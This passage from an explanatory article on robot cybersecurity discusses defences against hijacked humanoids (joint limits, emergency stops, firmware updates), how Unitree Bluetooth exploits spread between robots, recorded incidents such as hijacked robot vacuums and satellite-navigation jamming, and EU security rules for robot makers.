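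Limits in the joints can restrict what the attacker does with this control. A motor has a maximum torque, and a joint controller with its own processor could block dangerous speeds or angles. The controller's limits offer little protection if the main computer can rewrite them. Quarta and colleagues found this weakness in the ABB arm's speed and position checks, because an intruder could change the control logic around them. Even reliable limits would not make a humanoid harmless, because it needs fast, forceful movements to catch itself when it stumbles, and limits that allow those movements may also allow it to punch someone.

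An emergency stop can end the attacker's control if it cuts motor power without going through the main computer. In the demonstration for Qiao, the robot had stopped responding to its controller, so a stop button that relied on the same software might also have failed. A factory arm's brakes can hold it in place when it loses power, but a humanoid collapses, and Laflamme puts the G1's weight at about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). Cutting power could therefore injure someone next to the robot, but it may still be better than leaving the attacker in control.

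Owners can also make the robot harder for attackers to reach. Mayoral-Vilches recommends using an isolated Wi-Fi network and switching Bluetooth off, although he says owners would have to hack their own robot to secure it properly. If every remote route is closed, an attacker has to be near the robot, which rules out most criminals. Qu claims in a summary that the voice attack, combined with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, could reach any Unitree robot connected to the internet, but the published demonstrations involved only a few robots.

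Firmware updates remove known flaws and can break an attack that depends on a particular version, but Makris warns that an intruder could secretly stop a robot from installing them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes weak protection of the updates themselves, which would let someone alter one and have the robot trust it. The weakness apparently affected all the models Unitree offered in February 2026. At that time, nobody had publicly documented a way to insert an altered file into the update process.

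### How far the attacks spread between robots

Makris and Finisterre called UniPwn "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. IEEE Spectrum reports this as a possibility, and the code Makris and Finisterre published only restarts a robot. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public database, includes an assessment that attackers cannot easily automate attacks using it. This assessment is a reason to test the claim, though it does not disprove it.

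At GEEKCon, the hijacked robot infected one other robot, which was offline, in less than three minutes. Accounts of the method differ. Fanatical Futurist mentions near-field communication, which normally works over a few centimetres, while OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* refers only to short-range wireless signals. An attack that required the robots to be almost touching would spread much less easily than one that used Bluetooth.

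Laflamme also tested the spread of UniBLEed, on two robots in the same room. The test proves that one G1 could attack another automatically. It does not show how the attack would cope with walls, mixed firmware versions or failed attempts. Suppose an attempt works 80% of the time and each robot can reach only the next one in a line. The chance of the attack passing through ten robots in a row is then

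0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

An attack would be more likely to succeed in a crowded warehouse, because each robot could reach several others and try again after a failure.

Unitree's ownership check should make the Bluetooth attack much harder to spread between robots with different owners, since the attacker now needs a key for each one. Robots that all belong to one account may still be at risk if the attacker gets into that account. Nobody has published a test of either case since the change.

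### Recorded incidents

The clearest malicious cases involve household robots. In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities. Australia's ABC News reported that intruders shouted racist abuse through the speaker of a vacuum in Minnesota and used another to chase its owner's dog. Ecovacs attributed the Minnesota case to credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other services. The intruders commanded the vacuums through the owners' remote-control function and did not need to deceive any sensors.

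Interference with satellite navigation is the best-documented attack on sensors outside the laboratory. In 2018, 46 drones fell during a light show in Hong Kong, and the organisers blamed jamming, which drowns out the real signals. In 2017, navigation receivers on at least 20 ships in the Black Sea placed the ships at an airport, which suggests imitation signals. The crews could see that they were not at an airport and continued to steer. It is often unclear whether the victims of such interference were its intended targets, because many armed forces jam satellite signals to stop drones and missiles, and the jamming also affects ships and aircraft nearby.

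The published takeovers of humanoid robots are demonstrations by researchers. After Laflamme's disclosure, the security company Rescana titled its notice *Critical Active Exploitation Alert*, but its summary describes what the two flaws would allow and identifies no victim. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) marks the Bluetooth flaw as absent from the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers may still have used the flaw, but Rescana's title is not good evidence of that.

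Robots have also hurt or endangered people without any sign of an attack. Zikai Xu of Darknavy told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured the foot of someone at his company, and that a quadruped had slammed into children at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025. He cited both as examples of unsafe robots, not of hacking. A software fault and a false command can produce the same movement, so an observer might not be able to tell them apart.

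The incident record probably misses some attacks. An intruder with root privileges can delete the logs that would reveal the break-in, and an owner who finds a robot on the floor may simply restart it. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about accidents. But a robot that attacked someone in public would almost certainly make the news, so a large number of unreported violent hijackings seems unlikely. People would be much more likely to miss secret recording through a robot's cameras, or an attack that makes a robot occasionally drop things.

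### What European law requires of robot makers

The European Union has adopted rules that address several of these weaknesses. Since August 2025, its radio equipment rules have required many internet-connected products with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to protect networks and personal data. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products with digital elements, including robots, and takes effect in stages.

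Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required makers to notify the authorities when they learn that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The duty also covers products already on the market. The Act would not by itself have required a report on UniBLEed, even if Laflamme had published a few weeks later, because a researcher's demonstration is not an attack. The Act also does not require authorities to publish every notification, so the public record may improve less than the authorities' own records.

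The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to design products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. If a flaw in a radio link can be fixed only with new hardware, a maker that still sells the old hardware would find it hard to meet those duties.

The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 and deals more directly with movement. Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. Where the risks justify it, they must also design control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The machine must keep evidence of interventions in its safety-critical software. This evidence could help investigators tell a hijacked robot from a faulty one, if an intruder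 on the main computer cannot erase it.
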